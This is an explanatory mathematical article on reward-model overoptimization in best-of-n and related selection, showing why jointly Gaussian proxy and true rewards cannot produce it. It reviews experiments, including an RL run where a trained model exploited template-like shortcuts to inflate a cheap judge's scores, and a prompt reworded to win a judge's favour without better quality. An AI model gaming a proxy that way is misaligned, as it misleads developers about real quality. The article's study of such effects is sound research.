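# Why jointly Gaussian proxy and true rewards never produce overoptimization

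## Selecting outputs by a proxy, and what counts as overoptimization

Choosing among many candidates by an imperfect score can lead to overoptimization, in which the real quality of the chosen candidates first rises and then falls as the choice becomes stricter, although their scores keep rising. It is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This matters for language models, where developers often generate several answers to a question, score each with a second model and keep the highest-scoring one.

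If score and quality are positively correlated and jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a normal distribution, then stricter selection on the score always raises expected quality. Overoptimization therefore cannot occur under this standard statistical assumption. To judge whether stricter selection on a particular score will eventually do harm, we need to know how real scores depart from the assumption, and we first need to define some terms exactly.

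### The two rewards and the pool

A basketball coach holds an open trial and can measure only height. The coach wants ability, which is the true reward, V. Height is the proxy reward, U, which decides who gets a place. The people who turn up form the pool, the distribution of candidates before selection. Height helps in basketball, but it does not guarantee ability. *New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that also uses the letters U and V, points out that a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player of 6 feet 3 inches. If the coach converts height into a predicted level of ability, so that U and V share a scale, the difference X = U − V is the error. A positive error means that the proxy overstates the candidate's ability.

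With a language model, the pool consists of the answers the model would give if asked the same prompt repeatedly. The proxy is usually a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They gave a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the answer with the highest proxy score from increasingly large sets of attempts. A larger reward model, which they called the gold model, supplied the true reward.

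| Answers drawn | Answer kept (in summary) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage on mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
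| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer appears within ten attempts, but wrong answers with higher proxy scores then replace it. The gold scores do not follow a clear trend, and the gold model rates the pothole above the sponge. A single prompt is therefore a poor guide, and the "true" reward in such an experiment is only the score of another, larger model. Researchers average over many prompts to estimate the expected true reward of the selected output.

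### Selection strength and how to measure it

The riddle example uses best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the pool and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Threshold selection instead keeps every output whose proxy reward is at least a cut-off c. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, frame their analysis this way, with a regulator who permits only system states whose metric is at least c. A softer method multiplies each output's probability by e^(λU) and rescales, which makes high-scoring outputs more common without excluding the rest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe this exponential reweighting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. The numbers n, c and λ set the selection strength in their respective methods.

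How well the proxy reward U tracks the true reward V depends on the pool of outputs. The correlation ρ, which is the covariance of U and V divided by the product of their standard deviations, summarizes this relationship across the whole pool as a single number from −1 to 1. The conditional mean curve m(u) = E[V | U = u] gives more detail by showing the average true reward of outputs at each proxy reward u.

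Best-of-n depends on the proxy only through this curve. To see why, replace each proxy reward by its quantile q, the output's place in the pool's ranking from 0 to 1. The winner's quantile is at most q exactly when all n draws lie at or below q, which has probability qⁿ. The winner's quantile therefore has density n·qⁿ⁻¹, and, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, set out, the expected true reward of the winner is

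E[V of the winner] = ∫₀¹ m(q) · n·qⁿ⁻¹ dq,

with m now drawn against the quantile. At n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of the pool with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The other 99% of the pool largely determines the correlation. A proxy can therefore have a respectable ρ and still go wrong in the very region from which best-of-64 takes its winners.

Selection methods are usually compared by how far they shift the distribution of outputs from the original pool, measured by the KL divergence. If p is the pool's distribution and s the distribution after selection, the divergence is the average of log(s/p) over selected outputs, in nats. An OpenAI post explains that when a rule accepts only a certain subset of outputs, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability in the pool, so keeping the top 1% gives log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, the customary formula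 is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, not an identity. The bound is close to the true divergence when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. In the paper's counterexample, the pool holds two equally likely outputs, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. Long answers seldom repeat word for word, so the formula is usually accurate for them, but it may be less accurate for two-word answers such as "A sponge".

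### A gap, a rise and fall, and an immediate decline

Writers on reward hacking often run together three observations that have different consequences for anyone choosing n.

The mildest form of overoptimization is a gap, meaning that the proxy overstates the true reward of the selected output. Selection produces a gap almost automatically, because outputs with large positive errors are more likely to be selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value. A gap can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a positive constant. This proxy overstates every output but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n under it can never lower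 expected true reward. The size of the gap also depends on the proxy's units and zero point, so comparing gaps from unrelated benchmarks requires calibration.

The gap between a proxy score and true quality can widen while quality stays the same. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judging model favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

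Overoptimization requires expected true reward to peak and then fall as selection strength grows, while the proxy reward keeps rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded a recent case in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on scores that an inexpensive judging model assigned against written criteria, and every 20 training steps they had a stronger model grade the same answers. On a medical benchmark, the two scores first rose together. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

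Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this, because it would shift a curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that a stronger judge whose errors changed during training could produce the same pattern, so they also examined which criteria the training judge was over-crediting and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

In an immediate decline, true reward falls from the first step of selection. Gui and colleagues found both this pattern and a rise followed by a fall on one programming benchmark, where they tested learned reward models on 32 candidate programs per problem. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs was highest at n = 2 and had dropped by 0.059 at n = 32. With Starling-7B, it was highest at n = 1, which amounts to picking at random, and had dropped by 0.165 at n = 32. Both patterns were uncommon. Only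 the Eurus case, out of 65 combinations of task and reward model, met their strict test for a rise followed by a fall.

The difference matters in practice because a small trial exposes an immediate decline. A developer who compares n = 1 with n = 4 will see the loss and discard the proxy. With overoptimization, the same trial shows a gain, so the developer adopts a larger n, where the harm occurs.

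Papers define overoptimization differently. Aouad and colleagues define it as any regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, including an immediate decline. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish an immediate decline from a rise followed by a fall, and add the possibility of a fall followed by a rise. The Gaussian result concerns the narrow sense, in which the true reward rises and then falls. A Gaussian proxy that is negatively correlated with the true reward can still produce an immediate decline.

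### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022 but had rarely measured it carefully, because each point on the curve would have required many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a "gold" model, a reward model of 6 billion parameters from the earlier InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the labels for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Because the gold model could score as many answers as they needed, they could follow the true reward at every selection strength up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

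Averaged over prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gold score relative to the pool's average. For best-of-n, a curve with two coefficients fitted the results well:

R(d) = d(α − βd) = αd − βd².

The coefficient α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises with d. The second term subtracts a loss proportional to the KL divergence, and β sets the size of that loss. If β were zero, the gold score would rise linearly with d without limit. Any positive β makes the curve a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). (The caption of one plot in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) At d = α/β the selected outputs are no better than a random draw from the pool, and beyond that point they are worse.

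The number of samples needed to reach the peak is very sensitive to β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak lies at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400. Halving β to 0.1 moves the peak to 25 nats, which takes an n of roughly 200 billion. So even with a positive β, the true reward may not fall at any n a developer could practically use.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran the larger experiment to test its prediction, so the evidence for the curve is stronger than a good fit alone would provide. The formula is still empirical, not derived from any model of the error, and the data supporting it end near 10 nats. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β shrank as the proxy grew. Under reinforcement learning the curve also rose and then fell, but it followed a different formula,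 R(d) = d(α − β log d), and reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, though it is sound within a single method.

Aouad and colleagues have since used the same design with newer models, pairing a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and taking n up to 8,192. They mainly studied the height of the peak, which grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. They also plotted the gold scores of all 8,192 answers for each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side than a normal distribution, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt, so a Gaussian pool is at best an approximation to such data.

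### Two Goodhart effects and a puzzle

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart failures into four categories. Causal Goodhart involves someone intervening in the system, and adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with other aims. The other two can arise from selection alone.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. An output with a very high proxy value then tends to have both a high true value and a lot of favourable noise, so its true value is predictably lower than its score. Only a proxy that measures the goal exactly avoids this effect entirely.

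Extremal Goodhart occurs when the ordinary relation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme proxy values. The relation may have been a simplification that worked only over the usual range, or a different process may generate the extreme cases. A coach who selected players by height from a large enough pool would pick someone like Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

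Regressional Goodhart explains the gap between proxy and true reward, but in its simplest form it does not explain why true reward would fall. If the true reward and the noise are independent and both normal, outputs with higher proxy rewards also have higher true rewards on average, however high the proxy reward gets, as a lemma in Gao and colleagues confirms. Under that model, a coach or developer who selects harder gets a true reward below the proxy score, but the average true reward does not fall. The gold scores in the experiment nevertheless fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violated the lemma's assumptions or some other Goodhart effect was present. They expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible, but ran no test to separate the two explanations.

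## Computing the gain in true reward when both rewards are jointly Gaussian

Whenever U and V are jointly Gaussian, the gain in true reward depends only on the correlation ρ, the standard deviation σ_V of the true reward, and how many standard deviations the selection rule adds to the average proxy reward. This covers the case of normal noise added to a normal true reward, as well as cases where the error is correlated with the true reward.

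### From a correlation to a straight line

Split the true reward into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder W:

V = a + bU + W, where b = ρσ_V/σ_U and a = μ_V − bμ_U.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward across the pool. So far this assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, because the equation simply defines W. The choice of a gives W an average of zero, and the choice of b makes W uncorrelated with U:

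Cov(W, U) = Cov(V, U) − b·Var(U) = ρσ_Vσ_U − (ρσ_V/σ_U)·σ_U² = 0.

Zero correlation rules out a linear trend in W as U grows, but not a curved one. For example, if U is standard normal and W = 1 − U², then W has mean zero and is uncorrelated with U, yet it is strongly negative for the outputs with the highest proxy rewards, which are the ones best-of-n picks.

Joint normality excludes such a case. Since W = V − a − bU, any weighted sum of U and W is also a weighted sum of U and V, plus a constant. U and W are therefore jointly Gaussian too, and when two jointly Gaussian variables have zero covariance, their joint density factors into a density for each, so they are independent. W then averages zero at every value of the proxy reward, and the conditional mean curve is a straight line:

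m(u) = a + bu.

The spread of true rewards around the line is also the same everywhere, with variance (1 − ρ²)σ_V².

Now take any selection rule that depends on outputs only through their proxy rewards. Its choices carry no information about W, so W still averages zero among the selected outputs. Averaging V = a + bU + W over those outputs and subtracting the pool's average leaves

gain in V = b × gain in U.

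If ρ is positive, so is b, and every increase in the expected proxy reward brings a proportional increase in the expected true reward. Overoptimization cannot occur, because it would require the expected true reward to fall as the expected proxy reward rises.

A positive correlation alone gives no such guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives the worst case over all true rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the lowest possible expected true reward after selection is

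r·E_s[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_s[U]²),

where E_s[U] is the average proxy reward of the selected outputs. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the pool's average of (s/p − 1)², with s and p the selected and original distributions, and for best-of-n it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Take a normally distributed proxy with r = 0.5. At n = 2 the worst case is still a gain of 0.18, against 0.28 under joint normality. At n = 10 the worst case is a loss of 0.42, where joint normality gives a gain of 0.77. A developer who knows only that the correlation is 0.5 therefore cannot tell whether best-of-10 helps or harms.

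### The gain under three selection methods

For best-of-n, let M_n be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner's proxy reward lies on average M_n standard deviations above the pool's mean, so the proxy gain is σ_U M_n. Multiplying by b gives

gain in V = ρσ_V M_n.

The proxy's standard deviation cancels because rescaling the proxy does not change which output wins. M_n rises with every increase in n, since an extra draw can raise the maximum but never lower it, but it rises slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) cites the classical upper bound √(2 log n), which M_n approaches as n grows. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations to the winner's expected proxy reward, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

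For threshold selection, write t = (c − μ_U)/σ_U for the cut-off in standard units, φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution. Then

gain in V = ρσ_V · φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)).

The ratio is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share of the pool above the cut-off. It is 1.75 for the top 10% of outputs, 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%. Raising the cut-off removes the lowest-scoring of the remaining outputs, so the ratio can only increase. Keeping the top 1% gains slightly more than best-of-100 because a set of 100 draws contains no output from the top 1% 37% of the time.

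Exponential reweighting multiplies the density of U by e^(λu). Completing the square in the exponent shows that the result is another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by λσ_U². The gain in V is therefore ρσ_V·λσ_U. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal standard deviations is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, which here gives λ²σ_U²/2. Substituting,

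gain in V = ρσ_V √(2 KL).

This has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n data, R(d) = αd − βd² with d = √KL, if α = √2·ρσ_V and β = 0. Best-of-n follows this straight line closely but not exactly. M_n is 92% of √(2 KL) at n = 10 and 94% at n = 1,000, so the Gaussian curve for best-of-n bends very slightly upward when plotted against d. A parabola fitted to it would have a β just below zero, whereas the values fitted to the experimental data were positive.

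### A worked example

Suppose σ_V = 1, ρ = 0.5 and U = V + X, where the error X is normal and independent of V. The covariance of U and V then equals the variance of V, which is 1, so ρ = 1/σ_U and the proxy's standard deviation is 2. The proxy's variance is 4, with 1 from the true reward and 3 from the error. The slope b is 1/4.

| n | M_n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gap between the gains |
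|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 1.62 | 4.9 |

Three quarters of every increase in the proxy reward is error. Someone who treated the proxy reward as the true reward would expect a gain of 6.5 at n = 1,000 but get 1.62. The gap between the proxy gain and the true gain more than doubles between n = 10 and n = 1,000, but so does the true gain, so a developer who has the compute for the extra draws is still better off making them.

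These are averages, and individual winners vary a good deal. Statisticians call the V-value that belongs to the r-th ranked U-value a concomitant of the order statistic. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), which applies the theory to a search algorithm, credits David and Galambos with its formulas for the mean and the variance. The mean for the top-ranked draw is the best-of-n result above. The variance is

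σ_V²(1 − ρ²) + σ_V²ρ² · Var(maximum of n standard normal draws).

Selection shrinks only the second term. In the example, the winner's true reward has a standard deviation of about 0.9 at all three values of n, only slightly below the 1 of the unselected pool. At n = 100, the winner has roughly an 8% chance of being worse than the pool's average. Fluctuating gold scores on a single riddle are therefore not evidence against joint normality, though a decline in the average over many prompts is.

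### The lemma of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues proved a version of the straight-line result for a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. In the notation used here, their lemma takes V to be normal and X to be independent of V, and gives

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) + ε.

If X is also normal, then ε = 0, because V and V + X are jointly normal and the formula follows from their covariance matrix. The lemma also covers noise with any other continuous distribution, provided it always lies within δ of its mean. In that case ε is not zero, but it becomes negligible compared with Var(X) as δ shrinks. For this case, the proof expands the density of V around the observed proxy reward and keeps the leading terms.

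Gao and colleagues interpret the variance ratio to mean that selection acts partly on the true reward and partly on the noise, in proportion to their variances. In the worked example, that proportion is one to three. Under the lemma, the gold score could only rise with the proxy score, so they took the fall they observed as a sign of other noise or another Goodhart effect.

For bounded noise, this inference needs one more step. The lemma describes ε only at a fixed proxy reward as δ shrinks, so it does not show that the curve rises everywhere for a given δ. When V is normal and X is independent of it, the slope of the conditional mean curve at u is 1 − Var(X | U = u)/σ_V². If X stays within δ of its mean, this conditional variance is at most δ², so the slope is positive everywhere when δ is smaller than σ_V. With wider bounds, the curve can fall in places.

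Unlike the lemma, the general derivation does not assume that error and true reward are independent. The observed rise and then fall in true reward under best-of-n therefore rules out every jointly Gaussian pair, including pairs whose error is correlated with the true reward. It does not show which assumption failed. The true reward might not be normal, the noise might have heavy tails, or the size of the noise might depend on the kind of output.

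In Gao and colleagues' data, the proxy score also grew roughly in proportion to d at large divergences, although it curved enough that a straight line fitted poorly. They interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and their curve's coefficient α as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and attributed the other coefficient, β, mostly to extremal Goodhart. The Gaussian model produces only two straight lines with different slopes, so it supports the first interpretation but doesn't explain β.

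### The shortfall from perfect selection

A selection rule can fall further behind the best achievable result even as its own results improve. Yu and colleagues measure this shortfall in their Proposition 2. They represent each answer as a list of numerical features drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and define the true reward as a weighted sum of some of those features. The proxy weights these relevant features correctly but also puts weight on irrelevant ones. Both rewards are weighted sums of the same Gaussian features, so they are jointly Gaussian.

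Yu and colleagues compare the answer that the proxy picks with the answer that a perfect scorer would pick from the same n candidates. If the irrelevant features contribute variance σ_X² to the proxy, the expected difference in true reward is

σ_V M_n · (1 − 1/√(1 + σ_X²/σ_V²)).

In the proof, the irrelevant features are uncorrelated with the true reward, so the fraction 1/√(1 + σ_X²/σ_V²) equals σ_V/σ_U, which is ρ, and the shortfall simplifies to (1 − ρ)σ_V M_n. This formula holds for any jointly Gaussian pair, because a perfect scorer has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and gains σ_V M_n, while the proxy gains ρσ_V M_n.

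With ρ = 0.5 and σ_V = 1, the shortfall is 0.77 at n = 10 and 1.62 at n = 1,000. It equals the gain because selecting by the proxy achieves half of the available improvement at every n. The shortfall grows without limit as n increases, so a chart of it could easily be mistaken for evidence of overoptimization, even though every increase in n makes the selected answers better on average.

The theory in *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a Gaussian model, which cannot produce the declines seen in the paper's experiments. When a reward model called OASST chose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. The paper's main theorem adds a penalty for unusual answers to the proxy and proves that, under suitable conditions, the expected advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n).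 Ordinary best-of-n still improves in that setting, so the theorem concerns recovering true reward that best-of-n misses. The evidence that the penalty limits a decline comes from the experiments, where accuracy with the penalized score peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. Yu and colleagues describe their setting as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language or reward modelling.

### Zero and negative correlation

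If ρ = 0, the slope b is zero and the true reward stays at the pool's average for every n. The proxy reward still rises by σ_U M_n, but the developer generates n answers and selects one that is, on average, no better than a random draw.

If ρ is negative, the same formulas give losses. With ρ = −0.2 and σ_V = 1, best-of-n lowers the expected true reward by 0.11 at n = 2, by 0.31 at n = 10 and by 0.65 at n = 1,000. The decline starts with the second draw, so the best choice is n = 1, and each further draw lowers the expected true reward by less than the one before.

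Independent errors cannot make ρ negative, because the covariance of V and V + X is then the variance of V. For ρ to be negative, the error must tend to fall as the true reward rises, by enough that Cov(V, X) is below −σ_V². The way people enter the pool can cause this. Suppose tall people come to the coach's open trial whatever their ability, while short people come only if they are exceptionally good. Height could then be negatively correlated with ability among those who attend, even if the two are positively correlated in the whole town.

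In the jointly Gaussian case, the sign of ρ determines whether the curve rises steadily, stays flat or falls steadily. Wahi points out that an imperfect proxy does not by itself determine the curve's shape. A change of direction would need a bend in the conditional mean curve, which is a straight line in this case. Gui and colleagues proved the corresponding statement for finite sets of scored answers, showing that the best-of-n curve cannot turn more often than the average true reward does when the answers are ranked by proxy score.

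### The breeders' equation

Plant and animal breeders faced this problem long before reward models existed. They want parents with high genetic merit but cannot observe it, so they select on measurable traits such as yield. In *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024) credit the statistician Cochran with the main results for selection above a cut-off. His formula, extended to account for practical matters such as the length of the breeding cycle, became the breeders' equation.

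Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, write the average gain in genetic merit H as R = kσ_Hρ_HI, where I is the index by which the breeder selects. The factor k is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion selected, so this is the threshold formula above in different notation. They note that R grows as the selected proportion shrinks, which is the Gaussian result for threshold selection.

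*Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials with directional dominance* gives another version, which multiplies the selection differential (the gain in the measured score) by the heritability. This is the rule "gain in V = b × gain in U", with the heritability as b. When the error is independent of the true reward, b equals σ_V²/σ_U², the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. The worked example describes a trait with a heritability of 25%.

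Joint normality is also hard to check in breeding. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa examined index values for 247 genotypes with histograms, quantile plots and two formal tests of normality. These checks cover only the index, the counterpart of U, but the theory requires the index and the genetic merit to be jointly normal, and breeders cannot observe genetic merit directly. A developer who has only proxy scores has the same problem. In the earlier example with W = 1 − U², the proxy is normal and would typically pass such tests, yet sufficiently strong selection on it lowers the true reward.

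### Where the formulas stop applying

Melchinger and colleagues caution that the breeders' equation strictly applies to a single population in which the correlation is the same for all candidates. For a language model, the natural population is the set of answers to one prompt, because best-of-n selects within each prompt. If each prompt's answers are jointly Gaussian, the gain on that prompt is its own ρσ_V times M_n, and M_n is the same for every prompt. The average gain over prompts is therefore also a constant times M_n, so it cannot rise and then fall as n grows, even if ρ is negative for some prompts.

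The correlation within prompts is therefore the one that matters. A correlation computed over answers to many different prompts can be much higher, because answers to easy questions tend to have both high proxy scores and high true rewards, but this doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. A single cut-off across all prompts is a separate problem because it changes the mix of prompts among the surviving answers. Melchinger and colleagues show that such a cut can substantially change the shares of different groups.

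The derivation also requires that selection act only through U. Without that condition, averaging V = a + bU + W over the selected outputs gives

gain in V = b × gain in U + average of W among the selected outputs,

and the last term can be negative. Reinforcement learning does not reliably meet the condition. It adjusts a model's parameters, and an adjustment that raises the proxy reward may also make some answers more common than others with the same proxy reward. Gao and colleagues note that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward signal, which adds KL divergence without raising either score. The formula ρσ_V √(2 KL) describes the idealized reweighting, and a training run may depart from it.

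The condition fails completely when someone manipulates the proxy directly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. If nobody has altered the grades, a higher grade predicts more learning, so selecting students by grade would find those who had learned more. Raising a grade by hand increases U, the grade, without changing V, the amount the student learned.

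Repeated selection can break the Gaussian assumption when the winners produce a new pool, as they do in breeding or when a developer trains a model on its own best answers. Selecting twice from the same pool by the same proxy is harmless, because selecting on U does not change the distribution of V at any given value of U. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* notes that selection generally destroys the normality on which the breeders' equation rests, so the assumption fails for the parents after one round. It cites earlier work suggesting that the resulting error may be small when a very large number of genes each have a tiny effect. Exponential reweighting, unlike most forms of selection, preserves normality.

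Finally, the straight line describes the pool, so nobody can check it at proxy rewards where the pool has practically no outputs. The highest proxy reward in a sample of 1,000 outputs is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. According to the reweighting formula, a training run that moved the model by 50 nats would place the average output 10 standard deviations above the mean. The original model would almost never produce such an output, so no feasible sample from the pool could confirm that the line continues that far.

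## Which property of the Gaussian model prevents a decline

A decline is impossible in the jointly Gaussian model because the conditional mean curve m never falls as the proxy reward rises. This property is sufficient on its own. The model also has normal distributions for both rewards, a straight conditional mean curve, the same spread of true rewards at every proxy reward, and tails that thin out very quickly, but none of these is needed to rule out a decline. Many pairs of rewards that are far from Gaussian also have a conditional mean curve that never falls, while some pairs that look Gaussian do not.

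### The value of one more draw

The expected true reward of the best-of-n winner, B(n), is the integral of m(q) against the density n·qⁿ⁻¹, where m(q) is the expected true reward at proxy quantile q. Raising n moves weight from low quantiles to high ones, so B(n) cannot fall if m(q) never falls as q rises.

Gui and colleagues make this exact by working out what one more draw adds. Suppose n draws have produced a winner, and the developer makes another. The new draw matters only if it beats the current winner, and then the expected true reward changes by the difference in m between their two quantiles. The winner jumps over a given level q when the first n draws all lie below q, which has probability qⁿ, and the new draw lies above it, which has probability 1 − q. Adding up the slope of m over all levels, each weighted by the probability of a jump, gives

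B(n + 1) − B(n) = ∫₀¹ m′(q) · qⁿ(1 − q) dq.

(Where m has a step, the size of the step replaces m′(q) dq.) The weight qⁿ(1 − q) is never negative, so a draw can lower the expected true reward only if m decreases somewhere. The weight peaks at q = n/(n + 1), so the effect of the second draw depends mainly on the slope of m around the middle of the pool, and the effect of the hundredth depends mainly on the slope near the 99th percentile.

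The same condition prevents a decline under the other two selection methods. Raising a cut-off discards the remaining samples with the lowest proxy rewards, and if m never falls, these have the lowest true rewards on average. Under exponential reweighting, the rate at which expected true reward changes with λ equals the covariance of m(U) and U in the reweighted pool, which cannot be negative if m never falls.

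### Turning points of the best-of-n curve

If m falls somewhere, B may or may not decline, because best-of-n averages over a band of quantiles. Gui and colleagues proved for finite sets of answers that B has no more turning points than m, and their main theorem extends this result to the whole pool. If the two curves have the same number of turning points, they rise and fall in the same order. For large enough n, B also moves in the same direction as m does at the very top of the ranking.

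The proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes. Treat n as continuous and suppose that m′ changes sign k times, the last time at quantile c. Dividing the gain from one more draw by cⁿ leaves its sign unchanged. Differentiating the quotient with respect to n multiplies m′(q) by log(q/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. This reverses the sign of m′ below c but not above it, so the change at c disappears and the product has k − 1 sign changes.

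By Rolle's theorem, a smooth function has a point of zero slope between any two of its zeros, so it has at most one more zero than its derivative. After k rounds, the integrand has a single sign, so its integral has no zeros. Each round removes at most one zero, so the gain from one more draw has at most k zeros, and B has at most k turning points.

The single-peak case is the most useful in practice. If m rises up to some quantile and then falls, B also has one peak, though the peak may be at n = 1, in which case B declines from the start. Once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help, because each increase in n gives relatively more weight to the falling part of m. A developer who knows that m has this shape can therefore stop at the first n where another draw brings no gain.

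### A single-peak claim that fails

Khalaf and colleagues claim that best-of-n behaves this well without any condition on the shape of m. According to their Theorem 1, which covers best-of-n and several related methods, the expected value of any bounded, non-negative true reward has at most one interior maximum or minimum as selection strength grows. If this were correct, a developer who had found a peak would know that stronger selection could not produce a higher expected true reward.

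A simple example contradicts the theorem. Let the true reward be 1 for outputs whose proxy quantile lies between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 for all others. The winner falls in the lower band with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ and in the top band with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so

B(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | 1 | 3 | 10 | 45 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B(n) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

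The curve has a maximum at n = 3 and a minimum at n = 45, then climbs towards 1. This is consistent with the result of Gui and colleagues, since m turns down at 0.9 and up again at 0.999. The sudden steps do not cause this shape, because replacing them with short, steep slopes would hardly change B.

The error in the proof is its use of a theorem of Karlin. The derivative of B with respect to n is the winner's average of the true reward multiplied by 1/n + log q. For a fixed n, this product is negative or zero at low quantiles and positive or zero at high ones, so it changes sign at most once. Karlin's theorem states that averaging a function against a suitable family of densities cannot add sign changes, provided the function is the same at every n. Here the function varies with n, because 1/n + log q crosses zero at q = e^(−1/n).

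Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim in their NeurIPS 2025 presentation slides, stating that for any method that favours higher proxy rewards as its parameter grows, the expected true reward "attains at most one extremum". The conclusion becomes correct for best-of-n if m itself has at most one turning point. Their synthetic experiment meets this condition. They scored 60,000 answers to a single prompt, set the proxy equal to the true reward for most of them, and reversed the relationship among the highest-scoring answers, so that m rose and then fell.

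The gap matters for HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues built on the theorem. HedgeTune takes a sample of outputs with known true rewards and searches for the n at which the derivative of B is zero. In the example above, the derivative is zero at two values of n, so a root-finding routine could return the one near 45, which is the worst choice.

A corollary in the same paper has a related problem. It uses the slope of m at the two ends of the ranking to sort proxies into four patterns, including a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, and an immediate decline. If m rises from 0.8 to 0.9 over the lowest tenth of the pool and then falls steadily to 0, its end slopes match a rise followed by a fall. But the second draw lowers the expected true reward by 0.16, because m slopes down over most of the pool.

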